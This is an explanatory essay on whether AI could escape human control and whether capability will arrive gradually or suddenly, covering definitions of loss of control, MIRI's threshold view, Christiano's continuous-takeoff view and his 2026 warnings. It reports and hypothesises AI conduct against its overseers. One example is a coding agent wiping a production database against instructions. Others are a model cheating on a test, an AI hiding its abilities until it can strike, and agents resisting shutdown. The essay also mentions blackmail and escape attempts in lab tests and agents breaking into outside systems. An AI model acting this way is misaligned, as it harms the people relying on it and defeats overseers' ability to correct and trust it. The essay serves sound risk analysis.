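# Could near-term AI escape human control, and will general capability arrive gradually or suddenly?

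## What losing control means, and what gradual and sudden progress mean

Loss of control is a possible outcome in which one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and the statistician I. J. Good raised this worry when computers were new. Legislators have recently taken it up. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the frameworks that require developers to prepare for loss of control.

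Researchers disagree about whether today's AI systems, or those of the next few years, could permanently escape human control. They also disagree about whether general capability, meaning the ability to do most of the cognitive work humans do, will arrive in small steps or in a jump. The two questions are linked because people learn to manage a technology by watching its weaker versions fail, and a jump would skip those versions. Some of the disagreement is about what the terms mean, so they need to be defined before the evidence can be weighed.

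### What counts as losing control

The opening definition follows the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science that draws on more than 100 experts and on advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The 2026 edition requires that recovery be "either extremely costly or impossible" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which Stix and colleagues noted left unclear whether a loss that people could reverse at ruinous expense would qualify. Under the 2026 wording, it does. A chatbot that gives a threatening answer does not count as a loss of control, and neither does an AI agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on computers or the world) that disobeys an instruction but stops when its user closes the program.

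Bengio, Clare and colleagues name three conditions that must all hold before such a loss can occur. The first is that the AI must be able to undermine control, which means hiding its behaviour from the people and software that monitor it, carrying out long plans in complicated surroundings, and defeating attempts to stop it, for instance by copying itself to new hardware.

The AI system must also be inclined to use those abilities harmfully. Someone could make it so on purpose, out of malice or because they believe humans should have less control over AI. The more common worry is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Training can produce misalignment by accident. In one experiment that the Safety Report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored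 it and navigated skillfully to the old spot, because it had learned to reach that place rather than to collect the coin.

People must also have deployed the system in an environment that gives it the opportunity to escape human control. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are (an energy grid or a financial network, for example), which channels the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing has chances to set up new machines for itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

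Since all three conditions must hold, a sceptic needs only one to fail. Some sceptics think AI will never acquire the capabilities, while others trust monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. But the conditions are not independent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in the feedback that trains them, and companies and governments also have stronger reasons to install more capable systems in sensitive places. If capability, propensity and opportunity rise together in this way, multiplying three separately estimated probabilities will give too low a figure.

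### Active and passive loss

These conditions describe an AI system that works against its overseers. The Safety Report calls this active loss of control and distinguishes it from passive loss. Passive loss happens when people delegate important decisions to AI because competitors do so or because they trust the results, and the decisions then grow so complex or opaque that effective oversight becomes impractical (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*).

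Passive loss of control can happen even if no system has a harmful propensity and every system does exactly what its owner asked. A small-scale version of the mechanism already operates inside AI companies. In a consensus statement on safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. This is not loss of control in the Safety Report's sense, because staff could presumably switch off the automated overseers and go back to slower checks. But a company racing its competitors may be unwilling to accept the delay.

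According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), AI can become difficult to control even while shutdown remains possible, because once AI-run activity has spread across infrastructure and institutions, stopping it may take coordinated action, independent alternatives and a clear idea of which harms a shutdown can still prevent.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) recounts that older writing on AI safety treated loss of control as a threshold, with a system either under control or not, whereas more recent work describes an erosion of human influence through drift and dependency. Both active and passive loss can be sudden or slow, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) rightly lists the speed of a loss separately from its active or passive character. An agent that hid copies of itself for two years before anyone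 noticed would be an example of active, slow loss. A government that handed its air defence to AI during a single crisis, and could never take it back, would have lost control passively and suddenly.

### Grades of severity and persistence

Losses also differ in size. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and judged only 12 concrete enough to put a price on. They rated these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way), and from the result they drew three grades:

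- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, an inflation-adjusted threshold from a United States government assessment of national-level events.
- **Bounded loss of control** can cause great damage or suffering. Containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

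The method behind the grades is weaker than the grades. Stix and colleagues used economic damage as a proxy for both severity and persistence, and because the literature contains little on persistence, they entered the same dollar figure on both scales. The 12 scenarios therefore fall along a diagonal, and no disaster could be rated severe but brief. Even the least damaging scenario causes about $30 billion in damage, so none of the 12 is graded a deviation. The examples of that grade are real incidents, such as a coding system wiping a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Human disempowerment, the usual end point of passive loss, is missing because it was too uncertain for the method.

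Still, the grades help clarify the Safety Report's definition, which covers strict loss and the more severe cases of bounded loss, but not deviations.

Some definitions don't require the loss of control to be permanent. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI is general-purpose AI) describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues observe that one could argue losses of control already happen by this standard, since a user whose model cheats to get a high score on a test has failed to direct it reliably. The wiped database is a stronger example. People who agree on all the facts about present systems can therefore still disagree about whether AI has escaped control, because they define it differently.

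Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that most writers on the subject never say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer with a splendid harvest who cannot cook, they point out, still goes hungry; command over the crop was never the point. On their account people stay in control while they can do four things:

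- choose and revise their goals;
- sense what is happening, decide what to do about it and intervene;
- muster enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- keep the goals of subordinate systems in line with their own.

People lose control when they can no longer do one of these things, whether or not any AI has gained control in their place. AI could therefore cause a loss of control while still far below superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control, as they define it, has been possible for a long time.

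This definition captures passive loss better than any test based on whether a model can be shut down, but it is broad. Under it, a supermarket chain whose ordering software fails for a week has lost some control, and few people would discuss that alongside human extinction. The Safety Report excludes such cases by requiring that recovery be impossible or extremely costly. Researchers are divided mainly over losses that meet this requirement.

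### Discontinuous, fast and slow progress

The words "gradual" and "sudden" blur the distinction between three kinds of progress. A discontinuity is a jump in capability far larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time. Fast continuous progress follows its earlier trend, but the trend is steep and may be getting steeper. Slow progress gives lawmakers, firms and courts time to see the effects of one change and adjust before the next. Whether progress is slow therefore depends on how quickly institutions can adjust, and the same rate of improvement can be slow for a software company and fast for a parliament.

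Continuous progress alone is little comfort, as an invented example shows. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose the time horizon of AI agents is one hour in January, and a regulator revises its rules every January.

| | Slow: doubles every 24 months | Fast and continuous: doubles every 3 months | Discontinuous: slow trend, then a jump |
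|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| April | 1.1 hours | 2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| July | 1.2 hours | 4 hours | 1.2 hours |
| October | 1.3 hours | 8 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Next January | 1.4 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |

On the fast path, progress stays on trend, so anyone who knew the doubling time could have predicted the final figure a year ahead. Even so, rules written for agents that can handle an hour of work apply, by the end of the year, to agents that can handle two working days of it. On the discontinuous path, agents make more progress between October and January than they would have made in seven years at the old rate, and studying the trend would have given no warning.

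A regulator who checks only once a year cannot tell the two paths apart. Someone who checks more often can, because the fast path produces agents with time horizons of two, four and eight hours, whose faults people can find and study before stronger agents arrive. Continuous progress therefore offers a chance of warning, and how useful that warning is depends on how quickly people can act on it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in early 2026 that the time horizon had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that rate, it grows to about 3.3 times its length in a year, which is between the slow and fast columns.

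Whether progress looks gradual or sudden depends on the timescale. The industrial revolution looks like a sudden jump on a chart of economic output over ten thousand years, but like steady growth on a chart that covers only decades. AI capability and use can also change at different speeds. An AI system may diagnose disease well in a laboratory years before most hospitals adopt it, so a person can consistently expect rapid progress in capability and slow change in society.

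### Self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

The classic reason to expect very fast progress comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which imagines a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make.

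Good made that last claim on the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Meeting this condition is the problem of control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge includes the condition when he quotes the passage in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, ends his quotation just before it.

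Three terms are associated with Good's idea. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion, in present usage, is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. "Singularity" is a looser term for the upheaval that would follow, and Vinge considered the arrival of superhuman intelligence its essential feature. In mathematics, the word means growth that reaches infinity at a finite date.

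Good's argument starts from a machine that already exceeds every human, and it leaves open how progress goes before that point. Progress could accelerate smoothly for years if somewhat weaker systems can already speed up research a little, but it would jump if self-improvement works only above some threshold of ability. Even if a machine can design a better one, each improvement may not make the next come sooner. Formal models of the intelligence explosion examine whether it would.

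### Agents in December 2026, and four positions

AI agents are now ordinary working tools. Unlike earlier text generators, they act directly on their environment and on the systems they connect to, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues note. Organisations gave them more autonomy during 2025 and early 2026. In February 2026 Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December the strongest agents, working alone or in large teams, were often completing software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The two figures do not yield a growth rate, because "often" is a lower standard than "reliably". The Safety Report concluded in February that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low for loss of control. That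 judgement predates the December agents.

Four positions dominate the debate over AI progress and control. Some people expect AI to become vastly more capable within a short time, leaving humans one attempt at controlling it. Others expect progress to stay continuous but become very fast, with warning signs but little time to act on them. A third group regards AI as a normal technology, whose effects arrive over decades as people and institutions adopt it, with humans keeping control much as they have over earlier technologies. The fourth position is about control more than pace. Its holders think people may give control away through delegation, one reasonable decision at a time, even if no AI system ever rebels and capability never jumps. This view is compatible with either of the first two, but it is harder to reconcile with the view of AI as a normal technology, whose defenders expect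 people to keep making the important decisions.

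## The view that capability will jump suddenly

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known defenders of the view that AI will become vastly more capable within a short time. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. They make their case to the public in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in many accompanying online essays. MIRI states its own position in *The Problem*, published in December 2024.

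Part of Yudkowsky's claim is that capability can improve at a steady rate and still transform the world abruptly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a later debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. When it climbs from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper, but when it climbs from 66 to 200, it changes everything in society. The AI stays on its trend throughout, so this is not a discontinuity. Yudkowsky also believes that capability itself may jump above its trend, which is a stronger claim and needs its own evidence.

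### The comparison with human evolution

A human brain is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee brain but has the same main parts. Humans have been to the moon without having an extra organ for engineering. In their online essay *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares infer that intelligence has at least one threshold. The brains of human ancestors grew gradually, and at some point a modest biological change began to have enormous effects. They argue that if this can happen to a primate, it can probably happen to an AI system. Yudkowsky has added that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, with far less impressive results.

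Brain size alone probably doesn't explain the difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky attributed most of the difference to better mental algorithms, because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly and would probably have produced humans much sooner if enlargement were enough. AI developers have since enlarged their models far more than evolution enlarged the brain. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and GPT-4, released four years later, had about 1.8 trillion, according to an unofficial estimate that Yudkowsky and Soares cite. The models became much more useful, but no release surpassed its predecessor by as much as humans surpass chimpanzees.

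In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky also argues from the fossil record that intelligence did not become harder to improve as it grew. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being worth the energy, a more efficient brain would have shrunk and left that energy to other organs. Hominid brains instead grew about fourfold, so better algorithms must have made further thinking more valuable. Engineers can plan ahead, which natural selection cannot do, and Yudkowsky sees no reason for their progress to stop at the human level.

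Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who leans towards continuous progress, replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes could greatly improve abilities it had never selected for. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company that has no sales department, opens one, and suddenly sells millions of products because it had neglected selling so badly before. AI developers work directly on making their systems useful, so they should find the easy improvements early, leaving too few to cause a large jump later.

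Yudkowsky answered that evolution did not select humans for science either. It favoured people who could chip handaxes and outwit their neighbours, and the resulting brains were general enough to design nuclear plants. He conceded that the path should look at least somewhat different when developers aim at generality, but he denied that this makes a smooth path clearly more likely. His answer shows that a leap is possible, but not that AI developers will overlook a crucial ability for as long as evolution did. Without that step, we can infer little about AI from the human case. The blog's author was persuaded not to put too much weight on it, which seems right for a single example produced by a process so unlike engineering.

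Human culture is another difficulty for this view, and Yudkowsky raised it himself. Humans reached the moon partly because language lets millions of people pool what they know. If pooling knowledge was the threshold, a species crosses it only once, and a smarter machine would not get the same gain again. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees with perfect communication would probably still never understand linear algebra, and that humans share knowledge so inefficiently that AI systems able to copy skills directly might gain much more. Yudkowsky and Soares concede more in the 2025 essay. They note that AI systems had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so neither is necessarily a threshold for AI.

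### General reasoning as a threshold

Another argument for a threshold, besides the primate example, is that long projects in unfamiliar fields require several abilities at once, such as planning, abstraction and memory. A system that lacks one of them may fail at the whole project, and improving its other abilities would then achieve little until someone added the missing one. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest long-term memory and continuous learning as candidates, but say they do not know which ability is missing or how close developers are to finding it.

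Yudkowsky's favourite precedents are inventions that either work or do not. The Wright brothers, for example, built the first aeroplane that could fly, rather than quadrupling the wingspan of a failed one. *Foom & Doom 1*, a more recent version of the argument, predicts that someone will discover a fairly simple core of intelligence that today's language models lack. If turning that discovery into superintelligence takes very little further research, takeoff would be sharp and confined to one project, even without an AI that improves itself.

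MIRI's best example from AI is the board game Go. Within a year, programs went from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of human games and surpassed every human player in three days. But Christiano can point to chess programs, which improved gradually. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn it by playing itself millions of times, but it can't learn to run a company or test a drug this way.

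In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call threshold effects their best guess, but "ultimately just a guess". They don't know where the thresholds lie, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that one is near.

### Research without the human brake

Human researchers currently set the pace of AI progress. For decades, engineers doubled the density of transistors on a chip about every 18 months. Yudkowsky asks what would have happened if those engineers had thought a million times faster. They would have done a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and if thinking were the only constraint, the next doubling would have taken about 47 seconds.

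Factories and experiments take time, so thinking speed is not the only constraint. MIRI accepts this, and compares a fast-thinking civilisation to a shopper whose car is a hundred times faster but who still has to queue. It expects such a civilisation to work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run simulations so that they need few slow tests. Both sides of the debate rely on assumptions about how far planning can replace experiments.

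Yudkowsky's 2013 report explains self-improvement using the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because some neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

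Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an AI that invests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent:

- If each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, progress fizzles out.
- If the return is slightly above one, growth resembles that of the world economy, though possibly faster.
- If the return is well above one and the AI can reinvest quickly, the result is an intelligence explosion.

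How soon an AI can reinvest its gains matters as much as how large they are. An AI that rewrites its own software or rents more computers can reinvest at once, but one that needs new chip factories must wait years. Fermi also understood his reactor well enough to approach the threshold in small steps, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody understands intelligence that well.

Yudkowsky expected most self-improving systems either to stall or to run away, and few to fall in between. He thought a runaway would start well below the level of I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, because natural selection produced human minds with no understanding at all, but he admitted that this estimate rested mostly on ignorance. Present experience fits his prediction of a narrow middle range poorly. MIRI itself notes that AI already speeds up software development, including AI research, and no runaway has followed.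 However, today's systems work alongside human staff, and his prediction was about systems that improve without outside help.

The economist Robin Hanson disputed the whole view in a 2008 blog debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world economy. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never took over the economy, and it lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason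 why a single AI, or a small team of them, would be an exception.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. A better mouse helps a researcher without improving the researcher's brain, while an AI that improves itself becomes a better researcher. Hanson did not see why this would give AI systems a larger cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

Whether one AI project could pull far ahead of the others depends largely on whether discoveries spread. Hominids pulled ahead of chimpanzees because their genes did not cross to the other species, whereas poorer countries can catch up with richer ones by importing technology. In 2013 Yudkowsky still expected one AI project to pull ahead, although the rapid progress of open-source chess programs had moved him somewhat towards Hanson's view. AI developers today mostly build on the same design, the transformer,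 which also supports Hanson's view. But even if AI projects share discoveries, humanity could fall behind AI systems as a group, because, as Yudkowsky points out, new mental algorithms do not transfer easily to human brains.

### Little economic effect before a decisive ability

Yudkowsky doubts that a gradually improving AI would transform the economy well before it could threaten anyone. Regulators can keep a working product off the market, but an AI could cause a catastrophe without their approval. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* reports that he has seriously said AI could end the world while ordinary buyers are still waiting for self-driving cars.

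An AI might also hide what it can do. Suppose a system intends to destroy humanity, has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and needs an IQ of 800 to build the necessary weapon. Its best strategy is to appear unintelligent for a year. Outsiders would see little change in the economy before a sudden catastrophe.

Regulation explains delays in transport better than delays in software. A company can adopt a coding agent without a licence, and many have, so AI has become useful in ordinary work well before gaining any decisive ability. A leap could still come later, but AI would already have changed the world by then. For concealment to work, an AI must become good at deception before people catch it deceiving badly. MIRI observes that the first systems to plot against their evaluators are relatively bad at it, which should give people some warning. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Will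 there be warning shots?* that such warnings have already come, including attempts at blackmail and escape in laboratory tests, and that humanity shrugged them off.

### Why present systems offer little reassurance

If AI capability will jump at some threshold, AI's harmless behaviour today is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that danger need not grow in proportion to ability. Their analogy is that primates partway to becoming human did not travel part of the way to the moon.

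MIRI gives a further reason based on goals. A chess program keeps trying to win despite the obstacles its opponent creates, and any system that completes long, difficult projects needs similar persistence. Today's chatbots seem to have no goals of their own partly because they are bad at such projects. As AI gets better at them, MIRI expects it to treat attempts to shut it down or change its goals as more obstacles to overcome. AI agents can complete increasingly long tasks, so researchers can now test whether this persistence increases too.

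MIRI thinks that testing an AI when it has no chance of taking over reveals little about what it would do if it had one, much as watching a candidate for high office play a board game reveals little about how that person would use real power.

Safety methods would therefore have to work on what MIRI calls "the first critical try". Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quoted in a review by Steven Adler, describes a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it must never try because it would succeed. Engineers can learn from failures only in the first period, but their methods must still work in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with the Apollo programme, whose engineers worked out the probable cause of the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 and redesigned the spacecraft. They say AI developers instead retrain a misbehaving model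 until the fault becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* calls this binary view "anti empirical" because no evidence from present systems could count against it. The essay argues that AI will pass human level in different skills at different times, and that a society with better AI will also be better at defending itself and at studying how to control the next system. A reply argues that any lesson from weaker systems depends on an untested theory of how minds change as they become superintelligent, and that such theories often fail the first time engineers rely on them in new conditions.

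The reply establishes that there is a risk, but not how large it is. If each generation of AI differs only a little from the last, developers can test their theory repeatedly before failure becomes irreversible, though never under the final conditions. MIRI's confidence is justified only if the last step is unlike all the earlier ones and defences fail to keep up. A review in Lawfare also lists what happens before the first superhuman system among three questions the book leaves open.

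A sudden jump would make this problem worse by skipping the intermediate systems, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not think their conclusion depends on one. They expect AI to surpass humanity eventually if it keeps improving, and they believe the outcome would be fatal whether progress is sudden or gradual. They see the possibility of a jump mainly as a reason to act early.

### MIRI's timing and its proposed ban

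MIRI wrote in *The Problem* that it could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and that it would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. The time that has passed since then hardly tests this view, because the range is wide and MIRI did not predict the early date, only declined to rule it out. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. This figure is a judgement, and *The Problem* gives no calculation for it.

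MIRI wants an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until people know how to make it safe, which could take several generations of researchers. It thinks humanity would probably not survive waiting to see what happens, because nobody can predict the point of no return. It also thinks oversight by the United States and a few allies would not be enough.

As an immediate step, MIRI proposes an "off switch" for the most advanced AI development. Governments would identify the relevant developers, track the specialised hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who can order a shutdown. MIRI hopes this will appeal even to people who reject a full ban, because governments could also use it against smaller failures, such as AI systems stuck in loops that slow the internet.

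## The view that progress will be continuous but may be very fast

Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI could far exceed human abilities and that people could lose control of it for good. But Yudkowsky thinks the world could still look much as it does now shortly before that happens, while Christiano expects weaker AI to have transformed it already.

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He made his case for continuous progress in the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave the alternative, a fast takeoff, about one chance in three.

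### Weaker versions come first

Christiano argues that for most technologies worth building, a slightly worse version is easier to build. If many teams want the technology and the worse version is almost as useful, someone will build the worse version first. He therefore expects a somewhat less capable AI to come before one that could take over the world.

This argument relies heavily on the profit motive. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano reasoned that six months earlier, half the money would probably have bought an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and its owner would have made enormous profits in those six months. Investors would pursue that opportunity, and the smaller one before it. As they spend more, the gaps in capability between successive systems shrink.

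Christiano also uses this to explain the sudden progress in Go. He thinks programs improved suddenly because a large laboratory took up a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He expects few such jumps in a field where rivals already spend heavily.

He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. Before any AI is great at improving AI, another will be mediocre at it. If some future system could improve itself beyond human reach in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and would already have done so.

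Yudkowsky objected that investors often fail to see which approach will succeed. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The first aeroplane came from a small project at the edge of a large field. These cases show that Christiano's rule has exceptions, and a cheap route to superintelligence that nobody is funding would be another. But so far, the main advances in general-purpose AI have come from the line of research that developers fund most heavily, as Christiano would expect.

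### A test based on world output

Christiano expressed his view as a prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. "Complete" means that the four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. This condition is needed because, in a growing economy, output also doubles over any four years that include a one-year doubling.

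World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of 2.8 percent a year. To double in four years it would have to grow by about 19 percent a year, and to double in one year, by 100 percent. Two invented paths show how the test works:

| Year | Growth on a path that passes | Growth on a path that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 3% |
| 3 | 10% | 3% |
| 4 | 15% | 3% |
| 5 | 20% | 5% |
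| 6 | 30% | 10% |
| 7 | 50% | 30% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

On the first path, output grows 2.7-fold from the start of year 4 to the end of year 7, so it completes a four-year doubling before the explosive year. On the second path, output grows by only 55 percent over the same four years. By the end of year 7, the first economy is 3.2 times its original size and the second is 1.7 times. A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore brings more change before the final year than a fast one does.

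This kind of progress is slow only by comparison. In its best years, the world economy has grown by about 6 percent. On the path that passes the test, growth exceeds that rate in year 3, and five years later output is doubling annually. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. The post describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

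Yudkowsky rejected the test because he thought regulation and concealment could keep a takeoff from showing up in economic output. In 2021 he mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly died.

His point that steady progress can have abrupt effects applies to technical measures too. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Perplexity fell fairly steadily as models improved, but nobody could have predicted the value at which a model would become useful, let alone dangerous. Christiano answered that he was happy to predict gradual change in jobs, revenue or any other measure Yudkowsky named. That is a fair challenge to someone who predicts jumps, but even if Christiano is right about every measure, nobody can tell from those predictions when AI will become dangerous.

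### The 2021 exchange and the Olympiad wager

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated these points in an online chat in September 2021. Christiano predicted that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks. He expected bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and thought they would greatly speed up programming before any catastrophe. For Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI, he suggested revenue starting below $10 million a year and doubling annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two.

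The exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky was hard to score because their predictions differed little until the very end. Christiano expected steady growth, and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until AI suddenly killed everyone. Coding tools have since improved in many steps, as Christiano predicted, but Yudkowsky's view allowed for that too. Christiano reasonably complained that someone who would not be surprised by either outcome should not claim credit for whichever one occurs.

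Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question with a date on it, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in any of the four years from 2022 to 2025. Christiano recorded the terms in the post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. Christiano gave a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth under his rules.

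Yudkowsky thought a gold medal about twice as likely as Christiano did, and Christiano agreed that a gold would give Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, or two-to-one evidence in his favour. Without a gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to one.

Yudkowsky won in the last year of the bet. Willison recounts in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42 in July 2025, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI's system was a general-purpose model that worked under the contestants' time limits without tools or internet access. A later comment on Christiano's post says he confirmed the result.

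Christiano had said that a gold would raise his probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. But he had also said that few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about crowded fields, and that there was hardly any earlier trend for a result to break. He called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field in which he had never worked.

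The route to the gold medal further weakens the case for a jump. A Google system had reached silver-medal standard in 2024, and Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted before the 2025 contest that the baseline was already high. Yudkowsky was right that AI might get good at competition mathematics sooner than Christiano thought, but it reached silver first, which is the kind of intermediate step that Christiano's theory predicts.

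### Christiano's warning in September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Christiano joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) said he had long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

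1. **AI may soon do all AI research.** OpenAI has predicted that AI could have the necessary abilities within 18 months. Christiano's own forecast runs from several months to several years.
2. **Automated research may feed on itself.** This would be recursive self-improvement. Christiano calls the evidence very uncertain, but thinks this feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If so, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer. He believes the result would be superintelligence.
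3. **Training may produce agents that seek power.** Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for success and so trains it to get as much reward as it can. An agent trained this way might undermine human control, acquire resources and cover its tracks, because doing so helps it reach goals that went along with reward in training.
4. **Speed makes misalignment worse.** The technical problem becomes harder as AI becomes more capable, and the cost of failure rises quickly. Christiano expects that people would permanently lose control of any superintelligence they built without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die.

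For the third step, Christiano cites "recent incidents" without describing them. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reports several cases in which agents escaped their restraints and broke into outside computer systems without OpenAI's researchers knowing. These cases show that agents can already behave this way, but not that a more capable successor would pursue power consistently enough to keep it.

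The second step seems the least certain. Without strong feedback, full automation could still speed up research, but developers would have longer to study each new system before the next one arrived. Christiano does not say how likely he thinks each step is.

Christiano does estimate the overall risk, at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. Taken literally, these figures imply a risk of about 6 percent in each of the second and third years if the first passes safely. But he warns against reading them so closely. He says they reflect his subjective beliefs and roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that he has no model that produces precise or stable estimates.

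By November Christiano sounded more worried. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he called the risk of an AI takeover in the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three unless the industry slows down. His evidence included hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

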